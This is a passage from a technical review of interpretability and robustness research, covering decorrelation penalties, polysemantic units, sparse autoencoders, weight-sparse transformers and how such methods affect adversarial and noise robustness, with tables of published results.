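If the scale is fixed and the variances all differ, rotation can produce only one set of uncorrelated directions, the principal components. These are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and they can themselves be mixtures of concepts. When two concepts, $a$ and $b$, were correlated and the toy network could store only one direction, it stored their principal component, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$.

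Decorrelation also causes a problem when the concepts themselves are correlated. Fur and ears often appear in the same pictures, so a fur detector and an ear detector would have correlated activations. Removing that correlation would change the meaning of at least one of them, as it did for the units that copied the two thermometers.

Activations with the same covariance can differ in sparsity. If only $a$ is present, with strength 1, the original activations are (1, 0) and the rotated ones are about (0.71, 0.71). Their L1 norms are 1 and about 1.41, so an L1 penalty on activations favours the original units.

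### Mixed meanings with units to spare

If superposition were the only cause of polysemanticity, a wider layer should solve the problem, since each concept could have its own unit. Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic units can also arise by accident, even in layers wide enough for this. A neuron's starting weights are random, so one neuron may happen to be the best match for two unrelated concepts, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and training then strengthens both matches.

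With $n$ concepts and $m$ neurons, any two concepts have a probability of $1/m$ of starting out matched to the same neuron. In the model they studied, the neuron keeps both only if it responds to them with opposite signs, which happens about half the time. The expected number of lasting collisions is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac12 = \frac{n(n-1)}{4m}.$$

For 256 concepts, this gives about 64 collisions with 256 neurons and still about four with 4,096 neurons. Simulations followed this trend.

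An L1 penalty on activations contributes to these accidents because it concentrates each concept on one neuron, even if that neuron already represents another. Noise in the activations can have a similar effect. However, each input in the simulations contained only one concept. If dogs and aeroplanes often appeared together, their effects on the neuron would cancel, which would push training to separate them.

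A decorrelation penalty would do little about these accidents, since two concepts that share one neuron create no covariance between neurons. Polysemantic neurons also don't prove that a network is in superposition. For that, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) requires evidence that the activations contain more recoverable concepts than there are units.

In language models, a neuron may also look polysemantic because of how people label its inputs. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money may be responding only to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies shared word forms as a confounder that earlier work on polysemanticity hadn't examined.

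### Decorrelation in language models

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, ran the most direct test of decorrelation in language models. They started with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. To the DPO loss they added

$$0.0001\,\|ZZ^\top - I\|_F^2,$$

where $Z$ contains normalised activations from one of the model's layers. As a measure of monosemanticity, they used 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs.

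DPO quickly raised this measure in Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, both with and without the penalty. The measure rose further with the penalty, especially late in training. But it isn't independent of the penalty, because making activations less alike raises the measure and lowers the penalty.

The measure also compares inputs, not units, and rotating the activations doesn't change it. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) for a text about dogs and (0, 1) for a text about aeroplanes. Their cosine similarity is 0, so the measure is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the activations are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the measure is still 1, although both units now respond to both subjects.

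Yan and colleagues justify the measure with a linear model in which $W^\top W$ is a diagonal matrix $D$ and the inputs satisfy $X^\top X = I$. They conclude that the similarities between activations, $X^\top D X$, also equal $D$. This isn't true in general. If $D$ has diagonal entries 1 and 4 and $X$ is a 45-degree rotation, the off-diagonal entries of $X^\top D X$ are 1.5.

They also found that, after training on toxic text, the most prominent units in the last layer were linked to words such as "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked". That looks like a coherent theme, but they list these words only for the model trained with the penalty. Without the same list for ordinary DPO, we can't attribute the theme to the penalty.

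The evidence that the penalty improves the model's behaviour is better. GPT-3.5 judged whether responses avoided toxicity, reframed negative thoughts positively and avoided sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Task | DPO | DPO with L1 | DPO with decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | Toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | **56.0** |
| | Reframing | 45.6 | 47.8 | **53.3** |
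| | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | **22.2** |
| Llama 2 chat | Toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | **43.0** |
| | Reframing | 69.5 | 62.8 | **75.8** |
| | Sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | **74.0** |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Toxicity | 56.0 | **58.0** | 57.0 |
| | Reframing | 78.3 | 83.6 | **84.2** |
| | Sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | **17.8** |

The average gain over DPO was 10.3 points for the Llama 2 base model, 8.4 for the chat model and 3.8 for Llama 3. The text describes L1 as worse in every setup, but L1 was slightly better on toxicity for Llama 3.

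The table gives no error estimates, and some test sets may have been small. All the Llama 3 scores for sycophancy are multiples of 1/45, so that test may have had only 45 examples. If so, the gain from 13.3% to 17.8% is a difference of two answers. Results also depended strongly on which layer received the penalty.

These results suggest that decorrelation can help preference training. Researchers could test whether it also gives each unit a single meaning by having a person or another model describe individual units, then checking how well the descriptions predict the units' activations on new text.

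### Class selectivity and accuracy

Single meanings may also come at a price in accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested a related property in image classifiers, namely how strongly each unit prefers one class of images. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They added the average index to the training loss, with a coefficient that could either discourage or encourage selectivity, and trained 20 networks with each setting.

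In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, reducing the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At an index of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the selectivity penalty, and it fell once the index dropped below about 0.10. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and to about 25% at the strongest.

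On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 didn't benefit from lower selectivity, but it hardly needed selective units either. Its selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only two percentage points.

A network penalised for selectivity in individual units could in principle preserve it by rotating it into linear combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. Even this maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, so rotation alone can't explain the result.

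However, class selectivity is only one kind of single meaning, and the index can score a unit with two meanings above a unit with one. A unit that responds equally to two unrelated Tiny ImageNet classes, such as cats and cars, and to nothing else would have a selectivity of 0.99. A unit that detects wheels and responds equally to 50 classes of vehicle would have a selectivity of only 0.60. The experiments therefore show that class-selective units are unnecessary and can reduce accuracy, but they don't show that the same is true of monosemantic units.

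### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for single meanings in combinations of units, without changing the units themselves. They train the autoencoder on the activations of a finished network. It converts each set of activations into a long list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Each latent has its own direction, and adding up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its value, approximately reconstructs the original activations. Training balances reconstruction accuracy against sparsity.

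Latents can also suffer from feature absorption and feature composition. In feature absorption, a latent for words that start with E might fail to activate on "elephant" because a more specific latent activates instead. In feature composition, "red" and "square" merge into one latent for red squares. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) reasoned that both problems create latents with similar directions, and added a penalty that pushes the directions apart. They cite DeCov as part of the same line of research.

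The penalty finds each latent's most similar neighbour, squares the cosine similarity between their directions and averages over all latents. Comparing all 65,536 latents with each other would take too much computation, so each training step divides them randomly into eight groups and compares only latents in the same group.

The results below are for two language models. BatchTopK is a standard sparse autoencoder that keeps only the largest latents in each batch, and Matryoshka is an alternative that learns broad and specific concepts at different levels. Explained variance measures how well the latents reconstruct the activations. Lower scores are better for composition and absorption.

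| Language model | Autoencoder | Explained variance | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | **0.843** | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.349 | **0.015** |
| | OrtSAE | 0.836 | **0.340** | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | **0.769** | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.323 | **0.022** |
| | OrtSAE | 0.762 | **0.316** | 0.070 |

OrtSAE cut absorption by more than half compared with BatchTopK and lost only 0.007 in explained variance. It also improved the composition score, but the drop in absorption is more convincing because absorption is measured by whether latents activate when they should. The composition score comes from a second autoencoder that reconstructs the latents' directions from a smaller set, so pushing those directions apart could improve the score even if the latents don't become more meaningful.

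Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the latents were easier to describe. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents, and a language model used the descriptions to predict which latents would activate on new text. OrtSAE's more distinct directions reduced specific errors, but its latents were about as predictable from their descriptions as those of the other two methods.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a similar penalty on the inner products between all pairs of directions. The penalty is meant to let researchers change one concept in a language model without disturbing others.

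Correlation may be the wrong target. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) concludes from theory that latents mix concepts that often occur together, whether or not those concepts are correlated. For example, two uncorrelated concepts that each appear in 80% of texts still occur together in 64% of them.

Researchers also disagree about whether latents are the network's basic units of meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger autoencoders contain concepts that smaller ones miss, and that many of their latents break down into combinations of simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched latents between separately trained autoencoders and found that some had close counterparts and others had none. Many of the unmatched latents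 were still interpretable.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports more encouraging results. In two large embedding models, which turn inputs into vectors, larger autoencoders recovered a growing set of stable latents. One would expect this if a fixed set of basic concepts exists, though a single autoencoder could still miss many of them.

Another approach is to apply the autoencoder to units' effects on the output instead of their activations. Melander and colleagues used one to find groups of channels that together affect an image classifier's output. These groups matched image classes more closely than single channels or activation-based groups did, especially in the middle layers.

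### Rules for tabular data

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTab*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the kind of network that TANGOS was designed for. Their method has five steps:

1. Train an MLP on the table with an L1 penalty.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden layer.
3. Freeze both and retrain the output layer to use the reconstructed activations.
4. Merge the autoencoder's decoder with the output layer, so that each class score is a weighted sum of latents.
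5. For each latent, search for a simple rule that describes the rows where it is most active.

The next table gives macro F1 scores, which average a combination of precision and recall over the classes. Higher is better.

| Dataset | Decision tree | MLP | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.795 | **0.815** |
| Customer churn | 0.735 | 0.751 | **0.752** | 0.750 |
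| Credit | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.700 | **0.716** |
| Spam | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.948 | **0.957** |
| Forest cover | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.878 | **0.942** |
| Gestures | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.634 | **0.638** |
| Cars | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | **0.974** |

XNNTab performed almost as well as the MLP and beat the decision tree on all seven datasets, but XGBoost beat XNNTab on six of them.

The evidence for single meanings is weaker. Elhadri and colleagues assume that the latents are monosemantic, and measure interpretability by the rules' length and coverage. The rules average about 2.4 conditions each, which makes them easy to read individually. A spam prediction uses about three active latents, but a forest-cover prediction uses 115, so explaining it would take roughly 250 conditions.

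The rules also leave much of the latents' behaviour unexplained. In the examples from the income data, they cover between 24% and 82% of the rows that strongly activate a latent. Several rules are near-duplicates. For example, one describes unmarried people aged 37 or under with little education, and another describes the same group up to age 34. Seven of the 15 examples are mainly about large capital gains, with different thresholds.

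Decorrelation penalties are meant to prevent near-duplicates like these, so combining the approaches could help. Researchers could add DeCov or TANGOS when training the MLP, or an OrtSAE-style penalty when training the autoencoder, and check whether the rules become more distinct and cover more rows.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make language models themselves easier to understand by removing most of their connections. They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero. With so few connections, a network can't as easily spread one concept across many units.

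To measure interpretability, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. A circuit is the set of units and connections that a network needs for a task. They replaced the activation of every unit outside the circuit with its average. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. One of its neurons detects quotations because its activation is positive for both kinds of opening mark. Another distinguishes the two kinds because its activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the string.

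This pair of neurons also illustrates the rotation problem. Apart from scale, they are the sum and difference of a double-mark detector and a single-mark detector, which is a 45-degree rotation. Both the neurons and the detectors have clear meanings, so even someone who understood the circuit perfectly could describe it using either pair.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The prediction was right, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behaviour on new inputs is stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than finding a small circuit alone.

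Only some units in the quotation circuit had one meaning across all the training data, and concepts in more complex tasks often spanned several units. The researchers chose the circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to individual weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have understandable roles, far more than in ordinary models.

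The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also don't expect sparse models to reach the capabilities of leading models. They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

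## Does decorrelation make networks more robust?

There is little direct evidence that decorrelating hidden units makes a network more robust. Separating the gradients of whole models has improved predictions on unusual data, but this may not apply to hidden units, which work differently. Studies of related properties, such as how selective units are, suggest that changing them can protect a network against one kind of disturbance but leave it more exposed to another.

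### Three kinds of disturbance

A robust model still predicts well when its inputs change in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. Three kinds of change matter here:

- random noise, such as small measurement errors in a sensor
- adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that someone calculates in order to cause an error
- data shifts, in which new data differ systematically from the training data, for example because a misleading cue has disappeared

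Jeffares and colleagues didn't report testing any of these. Their test rows came from the same datasets as their training rows, and they used noise only as a competing training method. An experiment with DeCov came closer to testing data shift. DeCov beat dropout when a false link between two digits disappeared from the test images, but the experiment couldn't show that removing the link caused the gain.

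### How far can a small change move a unit?

If an input changes by a small vector $\delta$, the activation of unit $i$ changes by about $a^i(x)\cdot\delta$. When no feature changes by more than $\varepsilon$, this gives

$$|a^i(x)\cdot\delta| \leq \varepsilon\,\|a^i(x)\|_1.$$

An attacker reaches the limit by moving every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the activation. Random noise usually changes the activation much less, because the effects of the changes in different features partly cancel. If the noise is independent across features and has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, the change in activation has standard deviation $\sigma\|a^i(x)\|_2$.

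The next table compares two units in a network with 100 input features:

| Attributions | Largest change if each feature moves by up to 0.01 | Standard deviation of the change if the noise has standard deviation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every feature | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 for one feature, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The specialisation penalty in TANGOS is the average of $\|a^i(x)\|_1$, so it directly lowers the limit on how much an attacker can change a unit's activation. In this example, sparser attributions make a unit ten times less sensitive to an attack but no less sensitive to random noise. The orthogonalisation penalty has no direct effect on either sensitivity, because it does not depend on the length of the attribution vectors.

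The network's output also depends on the outgoing weights. For $f = \sum_k \alpha_k h_k$, the output changes by at most about

$$\varepsilon\sum_k|\alpha_k|\,\|a^k(x)\|_1.$$

Rescaling a unit leaves this limit unchanged, so a low specialisation loss doesn't guarantee a robust output.

Low overlap can still help against random noise. In the earlier example of ten equally weighted units, the output's gradient was about a third as long with perpendicular attributions as with parallel ones, so noise would move the output about a third as much. An attacker can cancel this advantage by changing every feature at once. If each unit has an output weight of 0.1 and an attribution of 1 to a single feature, moving every feature by 0.1 can change the output by 0.1, whether the units use the same feature or ten different ones.

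All of this holds only for very small changes to the input, since a unit with zero attribution on one input may turn on at a nearby input and rise steeply from there. An exact guarantee would require knowing the largest gradient over all the inputs an attacker could reach, but TANGOS penalises gradients only at the training examples.

### Penalising the gradient of the loss

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested gradient penalties as a defence against adversarial attacks. They used double backpropagation, a 1992 method that penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. One of their attacks was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increases the loss.

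On three image datasets, the penalised networks performed well on images altered to fool other networks. They generally did better than adversarially trained networks when the alterations were larger than those used in adversarial training. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients, and the resulting images also fooled all the other networks. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best overall protection on photographs of house numbers, but those networks still failed on images made to fool a gradient-penalised network.

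The experiments also showed that a defence can seem more effective than it is. Distillation, which trains a network on another network's predicted probabilities, made the gradients vanish on many images. The attack then left those images unchanged, so the network's predictions stayed the same. When Ross and Doshi-Velez used perturbations from a different network, they did fool the distilled networks. A robustness test of TANGOS would need a similar check, because its specialisation penalty also shrinks gradients.

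They then asked 11 people to look at altered digits and give the two most plausible labels for each. Every altered image had fooled its network into choosing a particular wrong digit, the target. A mistake counted as reasonable if the person found the target plausible or couldn't recognise any digit. The results, in percent, were:

| Training | MNIST, target most plausible | MNIST, mistake reasonable | House numbers, target most plausible | House numbers, mistake reasonable |
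|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 26.0 | 40.0 | 63.3 |
| Distillation | 0.0 | 23.5 | 1.7 | 25.4 |
| Gradient penalty | **16.4** | **41.8** | **46.3** | **81.5** |

Higher numbers mean that fooling the network required changes that also affected what people saw. But the study was small. Each person saw ten images per type of network, split between the two datasets in the overall results, so 16.4% probably represents about nine judgments. The p-values for the difference in unreasonable mistakes compared with ordinary training were 0.07 and 0.08. The ratings also left out adversarially trained networks, which are the most important comparison.

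Gradient penalties haven't replaced adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis still describe as the dominant defence (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025).

### Separating the gradients of whole models

Ensembles offer better evidence that separate gradients can help. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) trained several networks together and penalised the squared cosine similarity between their output gradients on the same input. Each network also had its own prediction loss, so it had to predict well by itself.

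The argument for the penalty also applies to hidden units. If small, independent noise of equal size affects every feature, the correlation between two models' responses equals the cosine similarity of their gradients. For two hidden units, attribution overlap is therefore the absolute correlation between their responses to such noise. But real disturbances often affect several features at once. For example, direct sunlight would raise the readings of two neighbouring thermometers, so two units that each copy a different thermometer would make similar errors even though their attributions don't overlap.

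To simulate a data shift, Ross and colleagues trained on the half of each dataset closest to the average input and tested on points from the outer half. The ordinary ensembles in the next table contain networks that differ only in their random starting points. The scores are areas under the ROC curve:

| Dataset | Random split, ordinary | Random split, separate gradients | Outer half, ordinary | Outer half, separate gradients |
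|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | **0.96** |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | **0.98** | 0.87 | **0.96** |
| Sonar | 0.91 | **0.92** | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Heart scans | 0.80 | **0.81** | 0.83 | **0.84** |
| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | **0.87** |

The gains on the outer half were large for two datasets and negligible for the other three. The validation data also came from the outer half, so the researchers could tune each method for the shift, which is rarely possible when a shift is unexpected.

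The method also helped when data were scarce. With 1,000 hospital visits for training, it raised the score for predicting deaths in intensive care from 0.684 to 0.711, while the best rival method reached 0.697. With the full dataset of more than a million visits, it did no better than an ordinary ensemble, and the weakest penalty available most often performed best in tuning. Ross and colleagues suggest that small or restricted datasets can be fitted in more ways, but that ordinary networks tend to fit them in the same way.

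Gradient-diversity training (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) and the method in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney and colleagues, 2022) also make gradients differ between whole models. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes another method with the same squared-cosine penalty, from the paper *Predicting is not Understanding*.

Two models can have orthogonal gradients and still rely on the same underlying cause, as *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) points out. Suppose two independent causes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, produce the measurements $x_1 = z_1$ and $x_2 = z_1 + z_2$. A model that uses only $z_2$ has to compute $x_2 - x_1$, so its gradient is (−1, 1). A model that uses only $z_1$ has a gradient of (1, 0), and the overlap between them is 0.71. If a penalty forces the gradients to be (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, both models depend on $z_1$, and both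 can fail if $z_1$ stops being a reliable cue.

These results may not carry over to hidden units for other reasons too. Suppose colour and shape both identify an object in the training images, but colour later becomes misleading. If one model uses colour and another uses shape, the second still works by itself. A single network might also have separate units for colour and shape, but its output layer could give nearly all its weight to colour. TANGOS trains all the units on one shared prediction loss, and nothing in it makes each unit a good predictor.

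### Protection against corruption or against attack

In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used a penalty to reduce class selectivity, which is how strongly a unit prefers one class. This raised a ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images from 13.5% to 17%. Accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption, and the results were similar after controlling for accuracy on clean images.

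Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. As the perturbations grew, networks with low selectivity lost more accuracy than networks with high selectivity. Selectivity and robustness also seemed to affect each other. A training method that improves robustness to corruption lowered selectivity, while adversarial training raised it. Changing selectivity made little difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel.

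The gradients explain only part of this. Low-selectivity networks had larger output gradients, which helps explain why small, targeted changes affected them more. But they were more robust to corruption, even though their units were more sensitive on average. Small gradients are therefore a poor predictor of robustness to large natural changes such as blur.

Class selectivity is different from attribution overlap, since a unit can depend on only a few pixels and still be active for many classes. We therefore can't use these experiments to predict how TANGOS would affect robustness, but they show that testing only one kind of disturbance could give the wrong impression of a method.

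Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, found benefits from more specialised features. They pretrained image networks without labels, froze them, and trained a simple classifier on their features. They compared ordinary features with two more monosemantic kinds. One came from a sparse autoencoder, and the other from a pretraining method that doesn't allow negative features. The accuracies, in percent, were:

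| Features | CIFAR-100, correct labels | CIFAR-100, 90% wrong labels | ImageNet-100, correct labels | ImageNet-100, 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **54.5** | 35.7 | **66.8** | 34.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 54.4 | 39.1 | 66.2 | 45.9 |
| Non-negative | 52.8 | **44.9** | 66.7 | **48.1** |

Learning is still possible with 90% wrong labels because the errors are spread evenly over the other 99 classes. Each wrong class gets less than 1% of the labels, while the correct one keeps 10%.

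This experiment tests robustness to bad training labels, not to altered inputs. In other experiments, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the test images. The monosemantic features again did better, and their advantage grew with the noise. The main experiments include no adversarial attacks. Both monosemantic methods also make features sparser, so sparsity could explain the gains.

They also analysed a model with two concepts and one hidden unit, and concluded that a single-concept feature separates the classes better once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. Their measure of separation divides the difference between the class averages by the product of the two standard deviations. Doubling a feature's values would halve this score without making classification any harder. The analysis compares $x_1$ with $x_1 - x_2$, which vary by different amounts, so it only weakly supports the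 experimental results.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether class selectivity helps networks handle noisy images. Leavitt and Morcos found that lower selectivity helped with corruption. Zhang and colleagues studied monosemanticity, but their measure is close to class selectivity because it scores a feature higher if most of the images that activate it belong to one class. Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout a network during supervised training, while Zhang and colleagues changed the final features of a network pretrained without labels, and either difference could matter. Applying both measures to the same networks would help settle the question.

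### Superposition and adversarial examples

Superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units, could make attacks easier because changing one concept also affects others. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis repeated this experiment with 100 concepts in 20 hidden units and a stronger attack. They changed the amount of superposition by varying how often the concepts appeared. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, though it dipped when concepts formed pairs with opposite directions. They also found that adversarial training reduced superposition.

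Gorton and Lewis's evidence from realistic networks is less direct. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet18 classifiers and found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the robust ones more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but adversarial training could also have made the activations simpler in other ways. In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351, while a weaker one raised it only to 128. They couldn't control superposition directly in these networks, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the networks more robust.

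Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. The network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into a few hidden units and picks the class with the most evidence. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the network had as many hidden units as classes. With fewer units, attacks succeeded, and their directions matched those predicted from the overlap between classes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

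The same account helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When the training data gave networks nearly the same arrangement of concepts, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with only 5% when the concepts were uncorrelated and the arrangements varied. Stevinson and colleagues also cite Wiedeman and Wang (2022), who showed that decorrelating features reduces transfer. Decorrelation could therefore protect a network against attacks developed on another, but it wouldn't necessarily help against attacks designed for that network.

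In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues compared how each attack affected other classes with the effects predicted from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two units before the output, and 0.16 with ten units. Without a bottleneck, stronger weight decay raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations describe the pattern of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also cautions that a formula for attacks doesn't by itself identify their cause.

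Decorrelating the units wouldn't necessarily remove this weakness. In the earlier example of three concepts in two units, the orthogonalisation penalty was zero, but the directions of the second and third concepts partly oppose the first. Suppose only the first concept is present, with strength 1. If an attacker raises the other two inputs by 0.1 each, the recovered strength of the first concept falls to 0.9, although its input hasn't changed. TANGOS and DeCov compare units, while superposition depends on the overlap between concepts. Reducing that overlap would require enough units for the concepts, or a penalty on the concept directions.

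### Does redundancy offer protection?

Duplicate units might make a network more reliable, since one could take over if another failed, but whether they help depends on the kind of failure. Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature with independent errors of variance 1, and two networks each average two hidden units. In the first network, each unit copies a different thermometer, while in the second, both units average the two thermometers.

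| Situation | Separate units | Duplicate units |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Error variance 0.5 | Error variance 0.5 |
| One thermometer always reads 0 | Output about half the true temperature | Output about half the true temperature |
| One unit fails and the other takes its place | Error variance 1 | Error variance 0.5 |

Both networks compute the average of the two readings, so a broken thermometer affects them equally. Duplicate units help only when a unit fails, because the remaining one still uses both thermometers. The effect of a missing input therefore depends on how the network as a whole uses its inputs. Low attribution overlap could help if it leads the output to use several sources of information, but it could also leave the output dependent on a single unit if no other unit uses an important feature.

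Evidence from ensembles supports the concern about losing parts of a network. In the learner collusion experiments, removing random networks from an ensemble hurt performance most when joint training had made their predictions, rather than their attributions, highly diverse. Leavitt and Morcos's results on corrupted images also suggest that spreading class information across many units can help, but they didn't test missing inputs or duplicate units.

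Researchers could test this directly by comparing TANGOS, dropout and L2 networks that have similar error on clean data. They could replace random input columns with their averages and, separately, switch off random hidden units. If redundancy protects mainly against damage inside the network, TANGOS networks should do worse than the others in the second test but not necessarily in the first.
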